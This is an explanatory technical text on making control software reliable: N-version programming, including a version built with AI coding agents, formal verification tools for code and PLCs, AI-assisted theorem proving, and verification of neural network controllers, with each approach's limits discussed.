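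Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each wrote a program from the same specification of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases. They compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully checked reference program, and counted an exception as a failure.

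The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

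The researchers traced some coincidences to shared misunderstandings. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

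Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than the 0.0007 for single programs. If all the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the formula would give about 0.0000015 for groups of three, almost 500 times lower than for single programs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of nearly 30.

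### Replies to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had promoted the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students had programmed casually, the testing was too light and the problem was too small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. One of them, Mark Joseph, also objected to the definition of failure, because if two versions give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and the system does not send a wrong result.

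In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. The critics' latest experiment had counted identical faults in the code, which cannot show that programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ. Knight and Leveson replied to Joseph that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed, since otherwise a program that stopped every time would count as perfectly reliable.

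The reply is stronger on the statistics than on the definition of failure. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. But whether a disagreement counts as a failure depends on the application. If three versions of the reactor's controller propose valve positions of 20, 55 and 90 per cent, the program can detect that something is wrong and hand over to the PID loop. A rocket doesn't benefit in this way because it has to keep steering. For the reactor, different versions may be more useful for detecting faults than for keeping it running.

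Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming to achieve extremely low failure rates, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that American regulators required of critical airliner systems, but they did not conclude that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no practical experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at rates that low.

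AI has made additional versions easier to produce, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models, and had them write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Over half of these 48 programs never failed on the million cases, but there were 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

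Many shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in line, that circle can be enormous, even though a circle whose diameter is the distance between the outer two would contain them all.

The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, because voting removed the effect of one very bad program but did not correct the geometric mistake that programs shared.

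In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in tests on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different language models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference.

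When redundant controllers are learned, the simulator is part of their shared specification. If it overestimates how much a valve cools the reactor, two networks trained on it will make the same mistake, and a voter comparing their outputs will not detect it. A PID loop tuned on the real reactor would not make this mistake, but a frozen thermometer would still affect all three controllers if they read the same one.

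## Can control code be proved free of run-time exceptions?

Handlers, spare versions and simpler controllers deal with a fault after it occurs at run time. Engineers can rule out some faults in advance through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a program meets a specification for every input in a stated range. The specification can simply require that no input in the range cause a run-time error, meaning an overflow, a division by zero, a read outside the bounds of an array, or any other unhandled exception.

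Testing cannot prove that control code is free of run-time exceptions, because nobody can try every combination of inputs. One of the two programs that can shut down a reactor at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has 84 inputs, according to *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003). Even if each input could take only two values, there would be 2^84 combinations, or about 19 million billion billion.

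### Following the feed flow through the program

The invented reactor's control code divides coolant flow by feed flow. If both meters can report anything from 0 to 5 litres a second, an analysis tool replaces each reading with that interval and works through the program with intervals instead of single numbers. The feed interval includes zero, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero.

The programmer then adds a check so that the program keeps the last good ratio if the feed is below 0.5 litres a second and divides otherwise. When the program divides, the feed is now between 0.5 and 5, so the ratio is at most 5 / 0.5 = 10. A later line multiplies the ratio by 1,000 and stores the result, now at most 10,000, as a 16-bit integer, which can hold up to 32,767. The table also shows a check at 0.1, which prevents the division by zero but not the overflow, because the scaled ratio could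 still reach 50,000.

| Step | No check | Check at 0.5 | Check at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed used in the division | 0 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Ratio | Division by zero possible | 0 to 10 | 0 to 50 |
| Ratio × 1,000 as a 16-bit integer | Not reached safely | 0 to 10,000, fits | 0 to 50,000, overflow possible |

The last good ratio needs a separate argument because it may come from any earlier second. If it starts at 1, then after one pass through the loop it is either still 1 or the result of a division, so it lies between 0 and 10. If the tool starts the next pass with that interval, it gets the same interval back. The bound therefore holds after any number of passes, and the tool doesn't have to simulate them.

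Intervals can also produce false alarms. Suppose a program computes the solvent as 0.5 × feed, subtracts it from the feed, and divides by the remainder. If the feed is between 0.5 and 5, the solvent is between 0.25 and 2.5. Subtracting the intervals gives a remainder between 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 and 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, which includes zero, so the tool warns again. But the remainder is always half the feed, so it never falls below 0.25. The lower bound of −2 comes from combining the smallest feed with the largest amount of solvent, which cannot occur together. The programmer can compute the remainder directly as 0.5 × feed, or use a tool that tracks how variables depend on one another.

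### Airbus flight software

The general form of this method is abstract interpretation, and its best-known tool for control programs is Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) and the French research agency CNRS developed for programs in C. No tool can decide correctly for every program whether an error will occur, so tool builders must choose which mistakes to accept. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée reports every possible run-time error and occasionally reports one that cannot happen. If it reports no errors, the program is therefore proved free of run-time errors.

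In 2003 Astrée proved the main flight-control software of an Airbus model free of run-time exceptions. AbsInt, which sells the tool, says the program had 132,000 lines of C and took 80 minutes to analyse on an ordinary PC. Monniaux (2019) reports that analysing the much larger A380 program took 14 hours, also without false alarms, and that the loss of Ariane 5 had renewed interest in such methods.

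Souyris and Delmas, both Airbus engineers, write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the tool first produced a small number of false alarms, which they had to eliminate for both safety and industrial reasons. Each remaining alarm might be real, so somebody has to examine it. Astrée does so well on flight software partly because its developers built in knowledge of the calculations such programs use, such as digital filters. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) describes success on large control programs generated automatically from formal descriptions, and such code is much more regular than most. The original tool also handled only programs that do one thing at a time. Miné and Delmas presented an extension, AstréeA, for programs that run several tasks at once, where a race condition like the one behind FirstEnergy's stalled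 alarms can arise.

### Contracts, model checkers and a proved compiler

SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, divides the proof by function. The programmer writes a contract for each function. For the reactor's division, the precondition might be that the feed is between 0.5 and 5 and the coolant between 0 and 5, and the postcondition that the result is between 0 and 10. The tool proves that the function meets its postcondition without a run-time error whenever the precondition holds, and that every caller satisfies the precondition. The conditions must therefore be established at each step back to the line where the meter reading enters the program. The solvent calculation would probably cause no false alarm, because SPARK's provers work with formulas and can use the fact that the solvent is half the feed. NATS used SPARK for iFACTS, which predicts conflicts between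 aircraft and is separate from the flight-plan software that failed in 2023.

Much plant software runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which read their inputs, compute, write their outputs and start again, many times a second. This cycle suits model checking, in which a tool explores every state a program can reach and, if one of them breaks a stated property, lists the steps that lead to it. The Turkey Point sequencers, whose latch let a real signal keep the outputs blocked, are a good example. The property to check is that the outputs are never blocked when there is a real signal and no test signal. A model checker would find a violation in two cycles:

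1. The test signal is on and the real signal is off, so the outputs become blocked.
2. The real signal arrives and the test signal clears, but the outputs were already blocked, so they stay blocked.

This fault went undetected at the plant for three years. It raised no exception, so an analysis that checked only for run-time errors would have missed it.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has had PLCverif, a model checker for PLC programs, in production since 2019. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes it as the most mature open-source effort of its kind. PLCverif translates Siemens PLC code for several underlying checkers and gives engineers sentence patterns for writing their requirements. Some checkers examine only a fixed number of cycles, so they miss faults that take longer to appear. Newer tools add an induction step, which shows that if a property has held for several cycles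 in a row, it also holds in the next.

*ESBMC-Arduino* is about another difficulty, the gap between the program engineers verify and the one that runs on the device. For example, the value of 50,000 in the table's last column would be harmless in a proof that assumed 32-bit integers, but the same program would overflow on a small board with 16-bit integers.

A compiler can introduce faults too, as PyTorch's did. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. By the mid-2010s, testers had found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but no case in which the proved parts of CompCert produced wrong code. The proof applies only to source programs without run-time errors, because the C language does not define what a program does after one. An engineer would therefore want a proof that the source program is free of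 run-time errors as well as a proof of the compiler.

### Darlington

Darlington's two independent shutdown systems were the first in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software. One drops 32 rods into the reactor, and the other injects a solution that absorbs neutrons. Ontario Hydro, the owner, had finished and tested the software when the regulator concluded from the documents that it could not judge whether the software was adequate. In 1987 the regulator hired the software researcher David Parnas, who recommended a rewrite. Ontario Hydro objected that rewriting a program with a good history would add danger, and in 1989 the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection of the existing code.

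In the inspection, one team wrote the requirements as tables, each listing conditions and the output required under each. Another team worked from the code and wrote a table for each routine that gave its outputs in terms of its inputs. A third team compared the two sets of tables and showed by hand that they agreed. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired employee who took part, includes one of the routines, which averages readings from neutron detectors in groups of three. It counts how many readings are within limits and divides by that count only if it is from one to three. Otherwise the result keeps a default value. The invented reactor lacked this check. The routine has 34 executable lines, and its tables would fill about 21 pages.

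*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) puts the verification effort at 35 person-years and its cost at C$4 million, about a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Delay was more expensive, because each month without a licence cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest. The survey estimates a delay of at least two to three months, although Parnas pointed out that vibration and bearing problems had also held up the plant. Kelly gives the cost of the verification as more than $18 million, assuming that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The C$4 million figure is more believable, because Craigen and colleagues were told that up to 25 or 30 people worked on the verification at one point.

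The participants disagree about what the review achieved. According to Parnas, it found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro staff said that no safety-related problems had been discovered, and Kelly saw "no increase in safety". Craigen and colleagues record safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version and none in the final one, which supports Parnas. Kelly's complaint that the process ignored the operating-system kernel, the compiler and timing is better founded, since a fault in any of these could also prevent a shutdown.

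In February 1990 the regulator allowed full power but told Ontario Hydro that the software was unsuitable in the longer term. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), the licence permitted no changes to the software because evaluating a change would have meant repeating the whole verification. For the redesign, the engineers wrote tables from the start and verified the design against the requirements, then the code against the design. A theorem prover automated part of the design proof. Wassyng and Lawford, who both worked on the project, report that checking the code became "remarkably straightforward", though timing remained the hardest part.

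They also give an example of a precise specification that was still unclear. It set a timing tolerance for each pair of input and output, but not for some intermediate calculations. One group concluded that these calculations had unlimited tolerance, and another that they had none. Both groups based their reading on the mathematics, and the design differed significantly from the one the verifiers expected.

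### Bugs around proved code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what can still go wrong after a successful proof. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three research programs with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These programs come from outside the process industries and keep copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program.

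The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Mature programs of the same kind without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had been effective. Eleven of the 16 were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, in some cases through an uncaught exception. Verdi's code assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so when only part had arrived, it tried to decode that part and raised an exception. Another bug made a server crash again on restarting if the first crash had left the last entry in its log file incomplete. A third crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a function whose proof did not cover stack memory.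 If one copy fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack.

The specification bugs caused no wrong results, but they would have let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's code discards duplicate requests. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded because the specification did not require it. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include discarding duplicates. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more basic because they could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

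Sixteen bugs in three prototypes cannot show how often proved software fails, but their location suggests where to test. The faulty connecting code and specifications usually came to only a few hundred lines, and a test kit the researchers built for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. If engineers proved the reactor's control calculation, the code that reads the meters and writes to the valve would deserve most of their testing.

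The analysis of the division also assumed that the feed reading lies between 0 and 5. If the meter's driver reports a broken sensor as NaN, the comparison "feed < 0.5" is false, so the program divides and stores NaN as the last good ratio. The proof is correct but does not apply, just as the Ariane 5 engineers' judgement about horizontal bias did not apply to a faster rocket. Dividing only if "feed ≥ 0.5" is true would catch this case, but a NaN from the coolant meter would need its own check. An analysis is safer if it starts from everything the instrument's driver can send, including NaN, rather than from what the process should produce.

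### Free of exceptions and still wrong

A program can be free of run-time errors and still control the plant unsafely. Suppose a program sets the reactor's cooling valve to zero once a second, whatever the temperature. Astrée would quickly prove that it has no run-time errors, but the reactor would still reach its trip point in five minutes. The program with outdated scaling constants, which cools for half the actual deviation, would also pass this check.

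Removing alarms can make a program more dangerous. A programmer may silence an overflow warning by limiting the value to 32,767. This replaces a crash, which a watchdog would detect, with a silent failure. The check at 0.5 has the same weakness unless something counts how often the program falls back on the last good ratio.

Engineers can prove stronger properties about what the program does, for example that the valve is at least half open whenever the temperature reading is above 165 °C. The program that always writes zero would have failed this proof. Such a property is harder to state, because somebody has to decide that half open is enough, and that depends on the chemistry. If a neural network computes the valve position, the property is also much harder to prove, unless a simple rule after the network enforces it.

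### Control code written by AI

Several research groups have connected language models that write PLC programs to verifiers, so that the model can try again when a check fails. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) did this with a compiler and a model checker. The success rate rose from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' average score for code quality rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. However, the model checker examined a design that the language model had written before the code, so a mistake in turning the design into code could go undetected.

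Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, made that criticism and checked the code itself. In their system, one agent plans, another writes the code, a compiler checks its syntax, and a model checker tests it against formal properties. If a check fails, a debugging agent suggests a correction, and after a set number of failures the system tries another plan. The researchers report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on their own benchmark. *AutoPLC* (2024) reports that its programs passed formal verification on 18 of that benchmark's 23 tasks (78 per cent). On two industrial platforms, Siemens' TIA Portal and CODESYS, more than 90 per cent of its programs compiled, at an average cost of $0.13 per task. These figures come from language models now about two years old, and the benchmark has only 23 tasks, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

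Passing verification also shows only that a program satisfies the property being checked. The worked example in *Agents4PLC* is a program with two push buttons and a lamp, which should light when the first button is pressed and the second is not. The property requires the lamp to be on in that case but does not require it to be off otherwise, so a program that left it on permanently would also pass. The generated program is correct, but the check does not establish this. With a similar property for a cooling valve, a program that never closes the valve could pass, and unreacted feed would build up in the cold reactor.

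Later work pays more attention to how the code runs. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that code that compiles may still behave wrongly, and that a later edit can invalidate an earlier verification. This matters with AI agents, which may keep editing after the check has passed. Their system combines a review of the specification with compilation and tests on a running controller, and the robot maker KUKA uses it in a product for PLC development. The paper reports a 45 per cent gain in development efficiency, which measures the engineers' speed, not how many faults remain.

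In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run AI-written programs against a simulated plant with 100 tasks. They record separately whether a program completes its task and whether it violates a safety condition. A program can do both, for instance by filling a tank on time with the overflow protection disabled. They also measure how often programs that passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs then fail the task or violate a safety condition.

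In *Trace2ST* (2026), agents running Anthropic's model Claude reconstruct a PLC program from recordings of its inputs and outputs. This could help a plant that has lost its source code, although a recording without an emergency contains little evidence of how the program should respond to one. The researchers also used Claude to develop the interpreter and evaluation scripts, then verified the results themselves. Using one model to write both a controller and the software that checks it risks a common-cause failure, because both could contain the same misunderstanding of the programming language. An established checker such as PLCverif would reduce that risk.

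### The price of a proof

Verification has been rare because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. According to *PROMISE* (2026), the operating system CertiKOS has fewer than 7,000 lines of verified kernel code and nearly 200,000 lines of proof, or close to 30 lines of proof per line of code. That effort goes into proving stronger properties than the absence of run-time errors. Proving only that a program has no run-time errors takes far less work, because tools like Astrée find the proof automatically.

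AI has considerably reduced the effort of proving code correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists two earlier AI provers that solved 33 and 48 per cent of their test theorems. A few months later, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presented a system that achieved the highest success rate on all five of its benchmarks, reaching up to 100 per cent on two. It also cut costs by up to 30.9 per cent compared with the strongest alternative. The test sets differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but AI provers are clearly improving.

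The estimated cost of proving a whole system depends on the prover. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) considers seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof consists of roughly 70,000 to 140,000 goals. At $12.60 per goal, the average for one AI prover, the proof would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in model usage. That average comes from mathematical and other benchmarks, and most goals in a program proof are probably easier. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) measured the cost of proving conditions that a verification tool generated from C programs. The proof phase cost an average of $0.36 per condition on one set and $1.03 on the other, and preparation added $0.12 and $0.17 respectively. At the higher total of $1.20 per condition, a reactor program with 500 such conditions would cost about $600.

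A small, well-tested program checks every step of these proofs and rejects false claims, so engineers do not have to trust the model that finds them. But if a model also writes the property to be proved, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property, so an engineer who knows the reactor still has to read the specification.

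## What can be proved about a neural network and the plant it controls?

A neural network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, so it is usually easy to prove that its code raises no exceptions. It is harder to prove that the network opens the cooling valve far enough, because that depends on weights that no engineer wrote. Network verification tools take the trained weights and try to prove that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the invented reactor, X could be every combination of a temperature from 160 to 170 °C and a feed flow from 1 to 3 litres a second, and Y could be the valve positions from 50 to 100 per cent.

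### A network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which turn negative numbers into zero and leave others alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the reactor's network has only two of them. Its first input, t, is the temperature's deviation from 150 °C in units of 10 °C. The second, q, is the feed's deviation from 2 litres a second. In the set X, t runs from 1 to 2 and q from −1 to 1. The network computes the valve position in per cent as

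u = 55 + 10 · ReLU(t + q) − 10 · ReLU(q)

The simplest check uses intervals, as for ordinary code. The sum t + q lies between 0 and 3, so the first ReLU gives 0 to 3 and the second gives 0 to 1. The valve position is therefore at least 55 + 0 − 10 = 45 and at most 55 + 30 − 0 = 85 per cent. The lower bound is under 50, so the check fails. This is a false alarm like the one in the solvent calculation, because for the valve to reach 45, the feed would have to be 1 litre a second in the first ReLU and 3 litres a second in the second at the same time.

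Splitting X into two cases removes most of this slack. If the feed is at or below 2 litres a second, the first ReLU gives 0 to 2 and the second gives 0, so the valve is between 55 and 75 per cent open. If the feed is higher, the first ReLU gives 1 to 3 and the second gives 0 to 1, so the valve is between 55 and 85 per cent open. The valve is at least 55 per cent open in both cases, which proves the property.

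Only the second ReLU needed a split, because t + q is never negative in X and the first ReLU therefore always returns its input unchanged. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so thirty could give about a billion. Verification tools therefore start with a bound that is quick to compute and split only where it is inconclusive, a method called branch and bound.

A better cheap bound uses straight lines. Between q = −1 and q = 1, ReLU(q) never rises above the line (q + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of the second ReLU gives

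u ≥ 55 + 10(t + q) − 5(q + 1) = 50 + 10t + 5q

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 1 and q = −1, where it equals 55. This proves the property without any split, because the formula includes the dependence of both ReLUs on the same feed. For the upper bound, a tool must use a line below ReLU(q), and any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 works. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 85 per cent, while a slope of 1 gives 75 per cent, the true maximum.

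### What the tools can handle

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN automates these steps. It searches for the best slopes, includes the conditions from each split in its bounds, and runs on graphics processors. It also handles image networks, transformers, and smooth activation functions such as tanh. Marabou, another well-known tool, is narrower. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists it among tools that accept only linear conditions on piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks.

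A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on equal-cost hardware. In 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Marabou did not enter. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

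Verification tools have improved a lot on a set of problems about 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The first verifiers used on these problems took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. Some other problems remain hard. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers, a set chosen to include many difficult ones.

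The 94 per cent may overstate what can be proved about a plant controller, because many of the problems test only whether a network's answer stays the same under tiny changes to one example, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph. A plant controller needs a proof for its whole operating range, which is much harder. Teuber and colleagues point out that tools for checking small changes sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, while the largest network on which they proved a property over the full range had 270. A controller with two dozen inputs and a few hundred units may therefore be near the limit, although the tools have improved since 2024.

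### The network and the plant together

Knowing that the valve is at least 55 per cent open between 160 and 170 °C is useful only with a model of the reactor. If a half-open valve provides exactly the cooling the reactor needs, then by the earlier formula for partial cooling, the temperature changes by 0.1 × (1 − u/50) °C per second. With the valve between 55 and 75 per cent open, the reactor cools by 0.01 to 0.05 °C per second.

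A reachability tool repeats this calculation for a set of starting states. If the reactor starts anywhere from 160 to 170 °C, the calculation puts it between 159.95 and 169.99 °C one second later. The tool then bounds the network's output for the new range and repeats the process for the next step. This gives a set containing every state the plant could reach at each moment. If that set never touches the unsafe region, the model is safe for the period covered.

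The calculated set usually grows faster than the true one. At 170 °C the invented network opens the valve by at least 65 per cent, not 55, and at 160 °C by at most 65, not 75. The true range after one second is therefore 159.97 to 169.97 °C. The calculated range is 0.04 °C too wide because the calculation paired the hottest reactor with the smallest valve opening. Such errors carry into the next step and can accumulate until the set covers nearly every possible state.

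The ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on this problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools and 12 benchmarks, none of them a chemical plant. The table shows the computing time three of the tools needed for a proof.

| Benchmark | State variables | Period covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
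| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle to a target | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
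| Quadrotor drone holding its height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The quadrotor has the largest state of any benchmark with a proof. JuliaReach could prove its property only after the range of starting positions and speeds was shrunk a hundredfold. On the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some faster times.

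The two robot rows suggest that engineers can make a controller easier to verify. In the second row, training used whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA's verification time fell from almost seven minutes to about two seconds.

These periods are short for a process plant. The invented reactor's network makes 3,600 decisions an hour, while most of these benchmarks cover 50 or fewer. One benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, covers 500 steps in 10 seconds. CORA could prove the required property only when the starting ranges were cut to 40 per cent of their width, and the task was difficult for most of the tools. The networks also had no more than a thousand units.

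The timing of the controller also matters. In a single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, and under continuous control the same network failed to meet the specification. A proof for a one-second cycle therefore may not hold if engineers shorten the cycle or if the computer sometimes runs late.

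### Proofs without a time limit

A plant runs for months, so a proof that covers a few seconds or minutes is not enough. An invariant is a set of states that the plant cannot leave once it is inside, so a proof that uses one does not need to follow the plant through time.

For the invented reactor, the set of all temperatures up to 170 °C is an invariant. If the temperature is between 160 and 170 °C, the valve is at least 55 per cent open and the reactor cools. If it is below 160 °C, the reactor warms by at most 0.1 °C in the next second even with the valve shut, so it reaches at most 160.1 °C. In both cases it is still at or below 170 °C a second later, and the same argument applies again, so the two calculations cover an unlimited period. The argument would have failed with the first interval bound of 45 per cent, because the reactor could have warmed by 0.01 °C a second at 170 °C.

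The invariant covers only overheating. At a feed of 1 litre a second, this network keeps the valve at least 55 per cent open, whatever the temperature. According to the model, the reactor then keeps cooling by at least 0.01 °C a second, or 36 °C an hour, and unreacted feed builds up. An engineer would also need to state and prove a lower temperature limit, which this network would violate.

Teuber and colleagues apply the same idea to systems too complicated for a proof by hand. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical processes described by differential equations. Engineers first define a control envelope, the set of actions allowed in each state, and prove that any controller that stays within it keeps the system safe indefinitely. This proof does not involve a network. A program then turns the envelope into a condition on the controller's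 inputs and outputs, and a verifier proves that the network meets this condition in every state of the invariant.

For the reactor, the envelope could be "at least 51 per cent open from 160 to 170 °C, and any position below 160 °C". If engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat only the last step, because the reactor and the envelope have not changed.

The conditions from the second step usually contain products and squares. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed. Existing tools accepted only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that divides the problem into linear pieces for the verifier nnenum and checks possible counterexamples against the exact condition. They then tested eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. Each network covers one possible previous instruction, such as "do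 not climb".

The tool proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a network told the pilot to descend after an instruction to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The tool found the first counterexample for each unsafe network in 2 to 83 minutes. A complete run, which mapped all of an unsafe network's counterexamples, took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours and found 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of inputs. Engineers can use this map to see where to retrain the network or take control away from it.

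In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but when they tried to prove it safe, they found that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its range. Trials in ordinary weather might never have shown this.

Another approach is to train a second network as a safety certificate, a function that defines an invariant set, and use a verifier to check it together with the controller and the plant model. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems with two to six state variables. Three tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six.

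### How far the assumptions reach

Each of these proofs concerns a model of the plant. Suppose deposits in the reactor's cooling jacket reduce heat removal by a tenth. With the valve 55 per cent open, the reactor now warms by 0.001 °C a second instead of cooling, so the argument for the 170 °C invariant fails. This network would still keep the reactor below 170 °C, because it opens the valve further at higher temperatures, but engineers would have to redo the proof to know that. A larger loss of cooling, or a reaction that speeds up more than the model allows, could push the reactor above 170 °C. The proof does not check whether the model matches the plant, but engineers can compare the two using measurements taken while the plant runs.

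The proof also assumes that the network receives the true temperature. If the program still uses the range of an old thermometer, as in the earlier example, it reads 170 °C as about 113 °C. With a feed of 3 litres a second, the network then opens the valve by 45 per cent, the reactor warms by 0.01 °C a second, and its temperature passes 170 °C even though the proof is correct about the network. An invariant based on measurements has to allow for measurement error, but no reasonable allowance would cover an error of 57 °C.

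Finally, the network in the proof may differ from the one in the plant. An outdated scaling constant or a faulty conversion between software frameworks changes the function the computer evaluates. Even a perfect copy gives slightly different outputs, because most proofs use exact real numbers and computers round their results.

### Rounding errors

Computers often run networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If a single-precision program adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, because single precision cannot represent 16,777,217. If the program subtracts first, the result is 1. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and that order can vary between processors, software libraries and sometimes two runs of the same program.

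Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a network violate a property that has been proved about it. They took images that a verifier called MIPVerify had certified for two image classifiers, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just confirm that no change within a small range would alter its classification. They then made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels, looking for an image within that range that the real program classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five ways of running the network, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method on graphics processors, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

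The darkened images were deliberately close to the limit of what the verifier would accept, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also describes violations for unaltered test images.

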